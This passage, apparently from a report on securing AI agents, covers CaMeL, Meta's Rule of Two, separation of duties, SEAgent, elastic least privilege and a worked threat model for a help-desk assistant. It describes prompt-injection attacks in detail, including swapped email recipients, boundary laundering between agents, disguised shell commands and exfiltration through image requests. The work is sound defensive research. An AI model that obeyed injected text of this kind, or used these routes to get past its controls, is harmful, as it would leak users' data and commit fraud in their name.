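Copilot's planned use of MXC would cover part of this. DonanımHaber's *Copilot, Windows'ta ipleri eline alıyor* reports that Copilot's Code section, which helps people build Windows apps, will use MXC when it runs programs. The Autopilot section, for agents that work more independently, will have access to local files and Windows actions. Running generated code in a container would not by itself limit what Autopilot does with that access.

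The plans infuriated system administrators, according to the headline of the Developpez article, which also describes the Copilot chatbot as widely unpopular. Administrators have a practical reason for concern, because in October Microsoft had not yet delivered the controls for managing agents across a company's PCs. It had not delivered Copilot's new access either, so it could still release the controls first.

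### What people can use now

By early December 2026, Microsoft had released only part of the design:

| Feature | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Agent accounts, workspace and Copilot Actions on local files | Preview for Windows Insiders since November 2025 |
| Folder consent for each agent | Added to that preview in December 2025 |
| MXC process, session and WSL containers | Generally available since 7 October 2026 |
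| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental |
| Company policies for MXC through Intune | Limited preview in November 2026 |
| Agent identities in Microsoft Entra, to separate agents' activity from users' | Announced in October 2026 as coming soon |
| Copilot's access to local files and Windows actions | Announced for Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of AI computers, "in the coming months" |

On 17 November, Microsoft said it was rolling out the Intune policies for supported agents, but three days later Nair described them as a private preview that covered only process isolation. Most companies therefore still depended on the policies that each agent's developer had written.

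Nair also gives an example of why companies need to manage an agent's identity as well as its files. A company may block an employee's PC from the mail system because the PC doesn't meet the company's security rules. If the employee can ask an agent to fetch the mail instead, the agent may get around the block. A rule that an agent can never have more authority than its user wouldn't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to read the mail, just not on that PC.

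## CaMeL and other designs that limit an assistant's authority

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, records where an agent found the recipient's address for an email and checks that record before the email is sent. A Windows container restricts which files and network addresses an agent can use, and Chrome's site limits restrict which pages it can read or write on, but neither records where the agent found the recipient's address.

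CaMeL lets hostile text in but limits what that text can change, so it doesn't depend on recognising it. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their attempts to the defence they face, have defeated many filter-based defences, as Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*.

### Two models and an interpreter

The idea began with Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which split an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted content, but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output, such as an email summary, under a label. The privileged model never receives that output and can only tell the software to display whatever has that label.

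In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, a programming language that current models already write well (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out code step by step, then runs the plan, calling the tools and passing text to the quarantined model where the plan requires it.

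The privileged model writes its plan using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, so a hostile email can't add a step. The plan can contain alternatives, such as accepting a meeting if the calendar is free and declining it if not. An email may affect which alternative the interpreter follows, but only among those already in the plan.

The interpreter also tags every value it handles. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). When the plan uses one value to produce another, the new value inherits the tags, a technique called data-flow tracking. CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, the word Hardy used for tokens that grant access, but CaMeL's tags only describe data.

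Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, the values it would receive and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Unlike an ordinary assistant, CaMeL can record where its data came from, because every value passes through the interpreter.

### Sending Bob the document

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. Suppose an attacker who can edit the notes has added an instruction to give the attacker's address as Bob's.

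| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What the attacker can influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the notes from the last meeting | The notes tool | The text of the notes |
| Extract the document's name | The quarantined model | The name |
| Extract Bob's address | The quarantined model | The address |
| Fetch the document with that name | The file storage tool | Which document it fetches |
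| Send the document to that address | The email tool, after a policy check | The recipient and the attachment |

The quarantined model can't send anything, but it can return the attacker's address as Bob's. The Dual LLM pattern would then send the document to the attacker, even though the attacker hasn't changed the plan. Willison learned of this flaw in the design from the paper.

CaMeL catches the false address at the last step. The address is tagged as coming from the meeting notes, an untrusted source. If the policy permits email only to recipients the user already trusts, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it. Another policy could use the document's tags and refuse to send it to anyone who isn't entitled to read it. This policy would also help if the attacker left Bob's address alone but changed the document's name so that Bob would be sent a salary file.

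These checks can interrupt legitimate requests too. Bob's real address would come from the same notes and carry the same tag. The email can go out without a prompt if Bob is a known contact, but if he is a new client, the user has to approve an address they may never have seen.

The split between the models also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. A company hosting the planning model would then see the request but not the meeting notes.

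### Who writes the policies

CaMeL needs policies that define which recipients are trusted, who may read each file and which tools need a check. The CaMeL paper says that users have to specify and maintain these policies, and may grow tired if they are asked for approval too often. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard, says that anything requiring end users to think about them makes him "deeply nervous".

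Developers and company administrators are better placed to write the defaults. A default can require approval before an email goes to a new address, but it can't include facts that only the user knows, such as whether Bob recently changed jobs. Asking the user many such questions risks the approval fatigue seen with coding assistants.

CaMeL also checks its policies against one tool call at a time, just before the interpreter makes it. Such a check can't easily enforce something that must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the possible paths through a plan before any tool runs. If a plan would disconnect a computer without the required approval, CaMeLoT finds the path that breaks the rule and returns it to the planning model, which can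 repair the plan. Its analysis of loops is deliberately cautious, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 74 tools in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, the chat program Slack and a travel service. It measures how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes. The CaMeL paper says that the design "effectively solves" the benchmark. Tests by other researchers in 2026 support the claim about security, but the assistant completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it.

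*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, compares the two on the same set of tasks, using an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. When the tasks included attacks, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 and SecureClaw 356.

The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, and its 68 unfinished tasks include any that the underlying model would have failed even without CaMeL. But the designs probably account for part of the difference, because SecureClaw lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result, whereas CaMeL's planner has to plan for results it never sees.

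Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One likely reason is that paying a bill can require an account number from the bill itself, which a strict policy treats as untrusted. The same kind of check catches Bob's false address, so a score for CaMeL means little unless the reader knows whether its policies were on.

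Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which tracks data under rules they proved sound. With its checks always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Such checks therefore need not make an agent much less useful, at least on these tasks.

Planning in advance becomes harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for AgentDojo contained about five tool calls and four branches. Plans from the fuller of two adaptations for computer use contained about 41 calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to allow for many things that might appear on the screen.

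Some loss of usefulness is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. With CaMeL, a user can ask an assistant to copy the action items from Julia's email into a to-do list, but not to carry out whatever the email requests, because the email would then determine the plan.

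### False content and gaps in the tracking

CaMeL can't stop the quarantined model from producing a false summary. If an attacker's email leads the model to omit an invoice or report the wrong total, the interpreter can record that the summary came from the email, but the user still reads false information. The same limitation applies to the halved financial figures in Måløy's attack on Copilot.

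Ji and colleagues demonstrated a more serious case in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to let their daughter in, using an ID from a recent message. Hostile text in the message gave the attacker's ID, so CaMeL ran the correct plan with the wrong ID. A policy that accepted only IDs from trusted sources would have stopped this, but it would also have refused the honest request, which relied on an ID from a message. Showing the owner the name registered to the ID would be a better check.

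The tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that could reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold. It starts with a note that the customer is rich and changes the note only if the balance is low. CaMeL tags a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes that value. If the balance is high, no step changes the note, so it stays untagged and the program can email it out, even though it now reveals that the balance is high.

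An outsider can't write the planner's program, so this leak would happen only if the planner itself produced such code. The example is therefore better evidence that CaMeL's tracking is incomplete than that an attack would be easy. The CaMeL paper lists a formal proof as important future work.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents share a task, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and placed an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

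The database agent returned the hostile text as data, and the coordinator never showed it to its planning model. But the coordinator then put the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model followed the instruction and added a step that sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. The finance agent that paid a stranger's invoice in an earlier example had the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending the instruction separately from the data, which keeps its tags, and showing the receiving agent's planner only the instruction.

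They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, using five underlying models:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

The improvement from 0.2% to zero is small, but the job applicant example shows how an attacker who knows about the boundary could exploit it. These agents ran without data policies, so the figures measure only whether attacks changed the agents' plans. The agents completed fewer tasks with the remedy, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

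Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent may be unable to read sensitive data but able to approve another agent's access to it. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss this. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another, but has not measured how well this works.

### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild much of the assistant. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a team can apply to almost any design in a few minutes. An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session without supervision:

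- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context, because text it has read can influence it until then. If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

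Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant. The user gives up something different with each option:

| Property to limit | Change to the assistant | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers |
| Sensitive access | It works in a test environment without private data | Help with the real mailbox |
| External action | It emails only trusted recipients, or the user checks each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

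The first option protects less than it seems to, because a trusted colleague can forward a hostile message. The last option is the most practical for a product, as long as the list of recipients stays short or the user reads the drafts.

An agent can sometimes change from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. A hostile web page could still influence how the agent reads those files, but the agent couldn't send them out. External communication has to stay off for the rest of the session, because restoring it would give the agent all three properties.

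### When two properties are already harmful

Suppose a public forum uses an agent to remove spam. The agent reads strangers' posts and can delete them, but it has no access to private data, so the Rule of Two allows it to run without supervision. An attacker could still write a post that makes the agent delete everyone else's posts.

Willison raised this objection in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe, but he pointed out that this combination can cause harm without any private data. He also noted that adding an exception would make the rule less simple.

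A reviewer can also misapply the rule by missing an indirect route to a sensitive system. In the case of Cline's issue workflow, a reviewer who looked only at its token could have concluded that it had no such access. But the workflow could reach the release workflow through a shared cache, so it had all three properties.

Meta says the rule targets the most severe consequences of injection and does not cover misinformation or an agent's own mistakes. It also warns that a user may approve a confirmation prompt without thinking. A team can reasonably use the rule to reject a dangerous combination early, but a design that passes still needs a review of what its remaining permissions allow.

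### Separation of duties

Accountants have long required one person to propose a payment and another to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the same principle to an agent that can run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is ordinary code with fixed rules, and the agent can't edit it.

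The gate approves the exact contents of the file that will run, and the executor can use each approval only once. Jing added both conditions after tests showed that an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it with a harmful one in one version, and reuse an old approval in another. Design reviews had missed both problems.

The benchmark contains 313 cases, including attempts to disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a protected folder's name in an unusual form. The main results compare how many disguised commands each configuration allowed with how many ordinary tasks it refused:

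| Configuration | Disguised attacks allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the last large drop in attacks and for all the refused tasks. The gate and the sandbox permitted different folders, so the gate approved some work that the sandbox then blocked. Using the same list of folders for both could remove some of those refusals. The refusal rate is uncertain because it is based on only six refusals in 54 tasks.

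The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attack commands in the real sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates nearly match, but none of the five commands was among those the model had predicted. In one case, the sandbox failed to stop a deletion on another drive. A team that relied only on the predicted rate would have missed that gap.

Jing also tested whether three language models could replace the gate if a prompt told them to require approval for dangerous actions. Overall, 94.7% of the disguised attacks succeeded. That figure overstates the danger for a product with an attentive user, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

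### Mandatory access control

Jing's gate examines each command, but a harmless-looking command can be the last step in a theft. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent to check the steps that led to an action. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules determine what each program may do, regardless of what the program requests.

To use SEAgent, a developer labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results are private or come from an unchecked source. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, agents and databases have exchanged information. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to that tool against its policies.

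For example, a text message might tell a messaging agent to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The settings agent has permission to uninstall apps, so checking its permissions would not reveal a problem. SEAgent can block the action because the graph connects it to the message.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where the average share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% with SEAgent's memory system on. The drop was much larger on tasks that needed two tools, from 74.39% to 50%. Because the security and usefulness results come from different benchmarks, they don't show how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would complete.

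The labels matter as much as the policies. In another API-Bank test, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the assistant used Wikipedia, which SEAgent labelled as unchecked, before saving health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would prevent the false alarms, but it would also remove the protection against malicious text on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Asking the user before saving the data would be safer.

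One of SEAgent's policies blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. This would stop an attacker from stealing a tax return, but it would also stop a user from sending one to an accountant. SEAgent can be set to ask the user first in such cases, but a user who chooses to always allow a particular path restores some of the excess permission.

### When a task's needs emerge as it runs

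Least privilege assumes that someone can specify in advance what access a task requires. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing build may not know which files are responsible until the agent has investigated. The cause could be a typo in one file or a change in another repository. Permissions limited to that one file may stop the work, while permissions that cover every possible cause give an attacker far more access than most repairs need.

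*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a similar example. Summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository takes two read-only tools. A broad GitHub token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and lets it use them in every repository the user can open. A read-only token for that one repository wouldn't cover the user's next request, which is to repair the code.

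*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes revealing dangerous tools only when the agent reaches the step that needs them. An assistant summarising an email has no tool for sending, forwarding or deleting mail, so a hostile message can't make it use one. If the user asks for a reply, the sending tool becomes available after a trusted check confirms the recipient.

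In tests with seven commercially hosted models, this prevented injected calls to the hidden tools as long as attackers couldn't forge the confirmation, but failed when they could. It also doesn't restrict what the assistant writes once it has the sending tool, so the same hostile message could still influence the reply.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose permissions that expand and contract during a task. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires automatically. Some combinations are always forbidden, including the three properties in the Rule of Two. The agent also has a budget that refills over time, and more powerful permissions use it up faster:

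*cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) for every borrowed permission*

Here *w* is the power of the permission, which in the proposal's example is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of that combination already present. When the session has one of the Rule of Two's three properties, *s* is 1.5, and when it has two, *s* is 3. The software refuses any request that would add the third.

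An agent asked to repair a public repository already has one property because it has read issues from strangers. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to read and write uses 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds a second property. In the example, the agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both permissions. This uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both at the start for 20 minutes.

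The proposal is new in showing these prices to the agent's planner before it chooses a step. Older systems also priced risky access, but they charged people, who had to think about every purchase. A model can compare prices without getting tired, but nobody yet knows whether it will choose the cheaper option, or whether it will put saving its budget ahead of finishing the task.

In a second example, a hostile issue contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. It can't publish their contents, because the session already combines untrusted input with private data and publishing would add the third property. The restriction remains after the loans expire, since the private code may still be in the model's context.

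Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding the combination, not the budget, stops this theft. The budget limits how much private code the agent can read. Their figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how well it would work in a product.

The fixed limit also blocks legitimate work. If the agent had read strangers' issues, a developer would need an exception from the owner to have it move private code into a public repository. An attacker who can't steal anything could still waste the agent's budget and interrupt its work.

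These limits apply only to permissions the agent gets through the lending system. The agent could bypass both the prices and the limits by using a GitHub login saved elsewhere on the developer's computer.

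## How to threat-model a new AI feature: a worked example

CaMeL and similar designs limit what a misled assistant can do, but a product team first has to work out which limits it needs. Microsoft divides threat modelling into five steps: define the security requirements, diagram the application, identify threats, mitigate them, and check that the mitigations work. The same steps suit an AI feature but need some additions, because a model may follow instructions it finds in its data.

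Suppose an online shop adds an AI assistant to its help-desk software, where customers write tickets and support workers answer them. In the first release, the assistant reads one ticket and shows the worker a summary in plain text. In the second, it can read much more. In the third, it can also email customers, issue refunds and change accounts.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram shows where information enters a system, where the system keeps it and where it goes. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, an article on Microsoft's method, build the diagram from four kinds of element:

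- interactors, the people and outside systems that supply or receive data
- processes, the programs that work on data
- data stores, such as files and databases
- data flows, drawn as arrows between the other elements

In the shop's first release, the customer and the worker are interactors, the ticket database is a data store, and the assistant is a process. A dotted line marks the trust boundary between the customer and the rest.

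Hernan and colleagues warn against diagrams in which data goes in and never comes out. In their example, the first diagram of a system that collects sales figures showed a database that nobody read. The client hadn't mentioned any readers, but a security review has to include them. With an AI feature, it is an easy mistake to end the diagram at "answer shown on screen". If the program that displays the answer loads remote images, the diagram also needs an arrow from that program to the internet. The data stolen in EchoLeak left Copilot this way.

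Engineers then look for threats with STRIDE, a list of six categories named by their initials:

| Category | Meaning | Example at the help desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes a ticket in a customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing something without permission | Someone alters an order record |
| Repudiation | Denying one's own action | A worker denies having approved a refund |
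| Information disclosure | Seeing something without permission | One customer reads another's address |
| Denial of service | Making the system slow or unavailable | Someone floods the desk with huge attachments |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities one shouldn't have | A customer issues their own refund |

A reviewer checks processes for all six STRIDE threats, interactors for spoofing and repudiation, and data flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. The team then decides which threats matter. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) uses the example of data travelling from a web server to a browser, where disclosure needs a remedy only if the team cares whether an outsider reads the data.

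### What STRIDE can miss in a language model

A hostile ticket can pass most of these checks. It may come from a real customer over an encrypted connection and reach the database unaltered, so nobody has spoofed an identity or tampered with the data. Reviewers also check the assistant for elevation of privilege, but nothing in that category would lead them to consider that a sentence in a ticket could cause it.

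*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods adapted for AI on a small company's real product, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The product's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, so reviewers have a lot to check even in a modest product.

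The method based most closely on STRIDE missed prompt injection. The other two, which listed it as a threat, found it in all four processes examined. All three methods missed five of the nine applicable categories on OWASP's list, including excessive agency and improper output handling, in which other software uses a model's output without checking it.

The study covered one system, and the researchers left out doubtful matches between a method's findings and OWASP's categories. It also doesn't establish that the product had excessive agency for a method to find. Still, the gap is worrying because the missed categories cover what happens after an injection succeeds. One of the seven company developers who reviewed a report of the results called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

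Researchers disagree about how to adapt STRIDE. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps six categories and gives them new meanings, so that tampering, for example, becomes the poisoning of training data or of the model. A shop that rents its model can do little about poisoned training data, so the extra category suits it better. But a category for injection mainly helps a reviewer notice how an attack gets in. To follow what the attack could do next, the reviewer needs more information on the diagram:

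- **Authors.** Each arrow into the model needs a label naming everyone who could have written the text. Hernan and colleagues note that a strict theorist might ignore data flows that stay inside a trust boundary. For a language model, that would be a mistake, because an old ticket in the shop's own database is still a stranger's text.
- **Prompt assembly.** The code that selects, shortens and joins text for the model should appear as a separate process. Microsoft calls this code "a first-class security boundary". If it copied a ticket's subject line into the assistant's standing instructions, a customer would be writing part of those instructions.
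- **Requests.** The reviewer should treat each arrow out of the model as a request that any of the labelled authors might have made.
- **Authority.** Each of those outgoing arrows also needs a note of whose permissions it uses.

### Assets, forbidden actions and identity

Microsoft's 2026 guidance lists users' trust and the correctness of answers as assets, alongside private data and the actions an agent takes. It says teams often give these less tangible assets too little protection. A summary that misstates a customer's complaint is therefore a security problem for the shop, even if no data leaks.

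Microsoft also advises teams to set "never do" limits early, for actions that no benefit would justify. The shop might decide that the assistant must never show one customer another's information, and never change the email address or password on an account. Instructions to the assistant can't enforce either limit. The shop can enforce the first by having the database refuse requests for another customer's information, and the second by giving the assistant no tool for changing email addresses or passwords.

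An agent can act under its own identity, under permissions that a user has delegated to it, or under a mixture of both. Microsoft's separate guidance from July 2026 says teams often fail to settle which. In the shop's first release, the assistant can use the worker's access to the open ticket. The third release answers tickets at night, when no worker is there, so it needs its own account, with a named owner and a written purpose. If the assistant kept using a worker's login, the records would show that worker issuing refunds at 3 a.m.

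The guidance also warns that permissions that look safe separately can be risky together. Access to email, files, a ticketing system or a code repository may seem low-risk on its own, but an agent with all four can combine them in ways nobody approved. At the shop, someone has to review all of the assistant's permissions together. Otherwise, the mail team might approve sending email and the support team might approve reading old tickets, without either team noticing that the assistant could now email old tickets to a stranger.

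### Intel's alternative

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, also start with assets but use a more formal method. They list eight types of AI asset:

- inputs
- outputs
- details that explain an output, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- the model's parameters
- its settings, known as hyperparameters
- the criteria for testing and monitoring it
- the results of those tests

An attacker can have nine kinds of power over an asset. Four are degrees of reading it, four are degrees of changing it, and one is withholding it. The "contribute" power, which lets an attacker add to an asset without being able to read it, makes prompt injection possible.

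A customer at the help desk has this power over the model's input. Because the output depends on the input, the customer also has a weaker, indirect power over the output, which Intel's researchers call "influence". The team records these powers once, then compares them with the powers that each newly published attack requires. An attack that needs only "contribute" over inputs is in scope. With an attack catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS, the team would have to trace each new attack through the product again.

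The method also covers components from other companies. The shop can't inspect how its supplier trained the model, so it writes down what an attacker might have done to the model before the shop started using it, and why it considers that likely or unlikely.

Intel's researchers apply the method to a company document search and to an assistant that writes Rust code. In the second case, an attacker publishes a harmful package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages. The assistant adds that name to the project without specifying the company's private source, and the build downloads the attacker's version. The attack depends on two ordinary permissions, editing a project file and running a build, which a reviewer might have approved separately. One proposed remedy is to wrap the build command in a program that always uses the private source.

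The Intel researchers didn't measure whether their method finds more threats than others or how long it takes. The method's asset types also describe the AI system in more detail than the business around it, so a refund would appear only as one kind of output. Microsoft's questions are therefore a better start for a shop adding one assistant. The Intel method should be worth the extra work for a company with many AI products or its own training data. The researchers present it as a complement to existing methods, and "contribute" is a useful description of an outside attacker in any of them.

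### Counting leak paths through three releases

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For data theft, the shop can also count the kinds of data between the two:

*leak paths = untrusted sources × data classes × outbound channels*

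These are the three parts of the lethal trifecta, and if any is missing, the result is zero. A data class here means information that the same people are entitled to see.

| | Untrusted sources | Data classes | Outbound channels | Leak paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release 1 | Ticket text | The customer's own information | None | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Release 2 | Ticket text, attachments | The customer's own information, other customers' information, staff notes | Remote images | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |
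| Release 3 | Ticket text, attachments | The same three | Remote images, email, web requests | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |

Release 1 can still cause harm with a count of zero, because an attacker could write a ticket that causes the summary to include a refund the shop never promised.

For Release 2, workers ask for summaries that cover attached invoices and for examples of how colleagues settled similar complaints, so the assistant now reads attachments and searches old tickets and staff notes. Its panel also shows formatted answers with product photos, which it can load from any URL. These are reasonable features, but together they let a hostile invoice make the assistant put another customer's address into an image request to the attacker's server. An attack can also be delayed, because a ticket that an attacker wrote in March can steer the assistant when a search returns it in June.

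Images are the only outbound channel in Release 2, so removing them would again leave the feature with none. The shop could instead load photos only from its own server, if that server doesn't fetch addresses supplied by others. The services that relayed Copilot's data did fetch such addresses.

In Release 3, the assistant answers customers by email and tracks parcels on courier websites. Ordinary code reduces each courier page to a delivery date and status before it reaches the model. If the model received the full pages, they would be a third untrusted source, and the count would be 27.

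Refunds and account changes don't appear in the count because an attacker can profit from them without receiving any data, so the shop has to list them separately. An attacker could have the assistant refund goods that arrived safely, or change the email address on someone's account and then reset the password.

### Recounting after four changes

The shop can keep most of Release 3 and still reduce the count to two:

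| Change | What enforces it | What the shop gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant sees only the verified customer's information | The database | Examples from other customers' tickets |
| Every email goes to the address on that customer's account | The mail code | Replies to any other address |
| The assistant can't show images or request web pages | The display and the missing web tool | Photos in answers and live parcel checks |
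| A worker approves each refund | The payment system | Instant refunds |

That leaves two untrusted sources, one data class and one outbound channel, or 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

The customer's identity has to come from their login, because an email's sender can be forged and a hostile attachment could give the model someone else's customer number. Microsoft advises each downstream service to check permissions itself instead of trusting the agent that calls it, so the database should refuse to return other customers' records even if the assistant requests them. Staff notes also have to be kept from the assistant, even those about the verified customer, since a customer shouldn't receive an email describing them as a suspected fraudster.

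The ban on images must also cover the emails, or the customer's mail program could leak private data when it opened the message.

An attacker could get around the fixed recipient if the assistant can change the email address on an account. The attacker can have the assistant change the address first, and the mail code will then send the customer's information to the new one. The count of two is therefore correct only if the shop's "never do" limit on email addresses is in place.

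Having a worker approve refunds doesn't change the count, but it limits theft. The payment system should show the worker the order, the amount and the card that will receive the refund, all taken from the shop's records. The model could write a persuasive explanation for a false claim, so its text shouldn't be the main thing the worker sees. The total refunded on each order also needs a limit, so that an attacker can't get a large refund by splitting it into small ones.

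OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a human worker in the same job. Companies already expect customers to mislead support staff, and their payment systems limit refunds whatever the staff believe.

### What the two remaining paths can do

Of the two remaining paths, one begins with ticket text and the other with an attachment. Both end in an email that sends the customer their own information. An outsider can't use either path to receive the data directly, but both could still cause harm.

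The attachment is the more useful route for a stranger. A dishonest seller could send a customer an invoice with hidden instructions, and the customer might innocently attach it to a complaint. The assistant could then email the customer from the shop's real address, quote personal details such as a real order number to make the fraud more convincing, and give the seller's phone number as the one to call for a refund.

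To use the ticket path, an attacker has to be signed in as the customer or persuade the customer to paste in some text. The assistant might then send a full order history to a mailbox that the customer's employer or family can read. Most people would find this less serious than a leak to a stranger, but it could reveal a medical purchase or the customer's new address to a former partner.

The shop could reduce both risks by using fixed email templates and letting the model fill in only a few fields, such as a delivery date. This would make the replies less helpful, so the shop might reserve templates for messages about payments. A worker could approve the other emails, but at a busy desk they would soon develop the approval fatigue seen in users of coding assistants.

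Microsoft recommends using impact to decide which threats get attention first, and likelihood to decide how to respond. It rejects the usual practice of multiplying the two, because a small likelihood can make a severe threat look acceptable. The Gemini assessment combined them in a matrix. If a team ranks threats only by impact, a dozen severe ones may end up tied, so the team can reasonably use likelihood to order them.

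Under Microsoft's approach, fraud in the shop's name is a high priority even if it is rare. The shop can't remove this threat while the model writes emails, so it plans a response. It records which account the assistant used, which customer it was acting for, what it read and what it sent. It also practises switching off the assistant and cancelling its access, since staff may otherwise discover during an incident that the login still works. A wrong delivery date is a smaller problem but probably a common one, so the shop has code compare every date with the courier's data.

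### What the count leaves out

The count measures how many of the listed routes an attack could take, not how likely anyone is to use one or succeed. Two easy routes could lead to more thefts than eighteen difficult ones. The formula also gives every route equal weight, although leaking staff notes about a late parcel is much less serious than leaking a thousand home addresses.

The count also depends on how the team groups sources, data classes and channels. If the shop counted invoices and photos as separate sources, the first version of Release 3 would have 27 paths without any change to the product. The formula assumes that every source can reach every data class and every channel. If the assistant read attachments in a separate session with no access to old tickets, some of those paths wouldn't exist. The count is therefore useful for comparing versions of one product under the same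 definitions, but comparing the shop's 2 with another company's 6 would mean very little.

A bigger weakness is that the formula omits any channel nobody listed, such as the stored documents in ReLeak. The help desk may have unlisted channels even in Release 1. A worker might paste a summary into a chat program that automatically fetches a preview of any web address in it. The software might also send error reports containing parts of tickets to an outside monitoring company. The zero for Release 1 is correct only if the shop has looked for such routes.

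### One per cent, a hundred times

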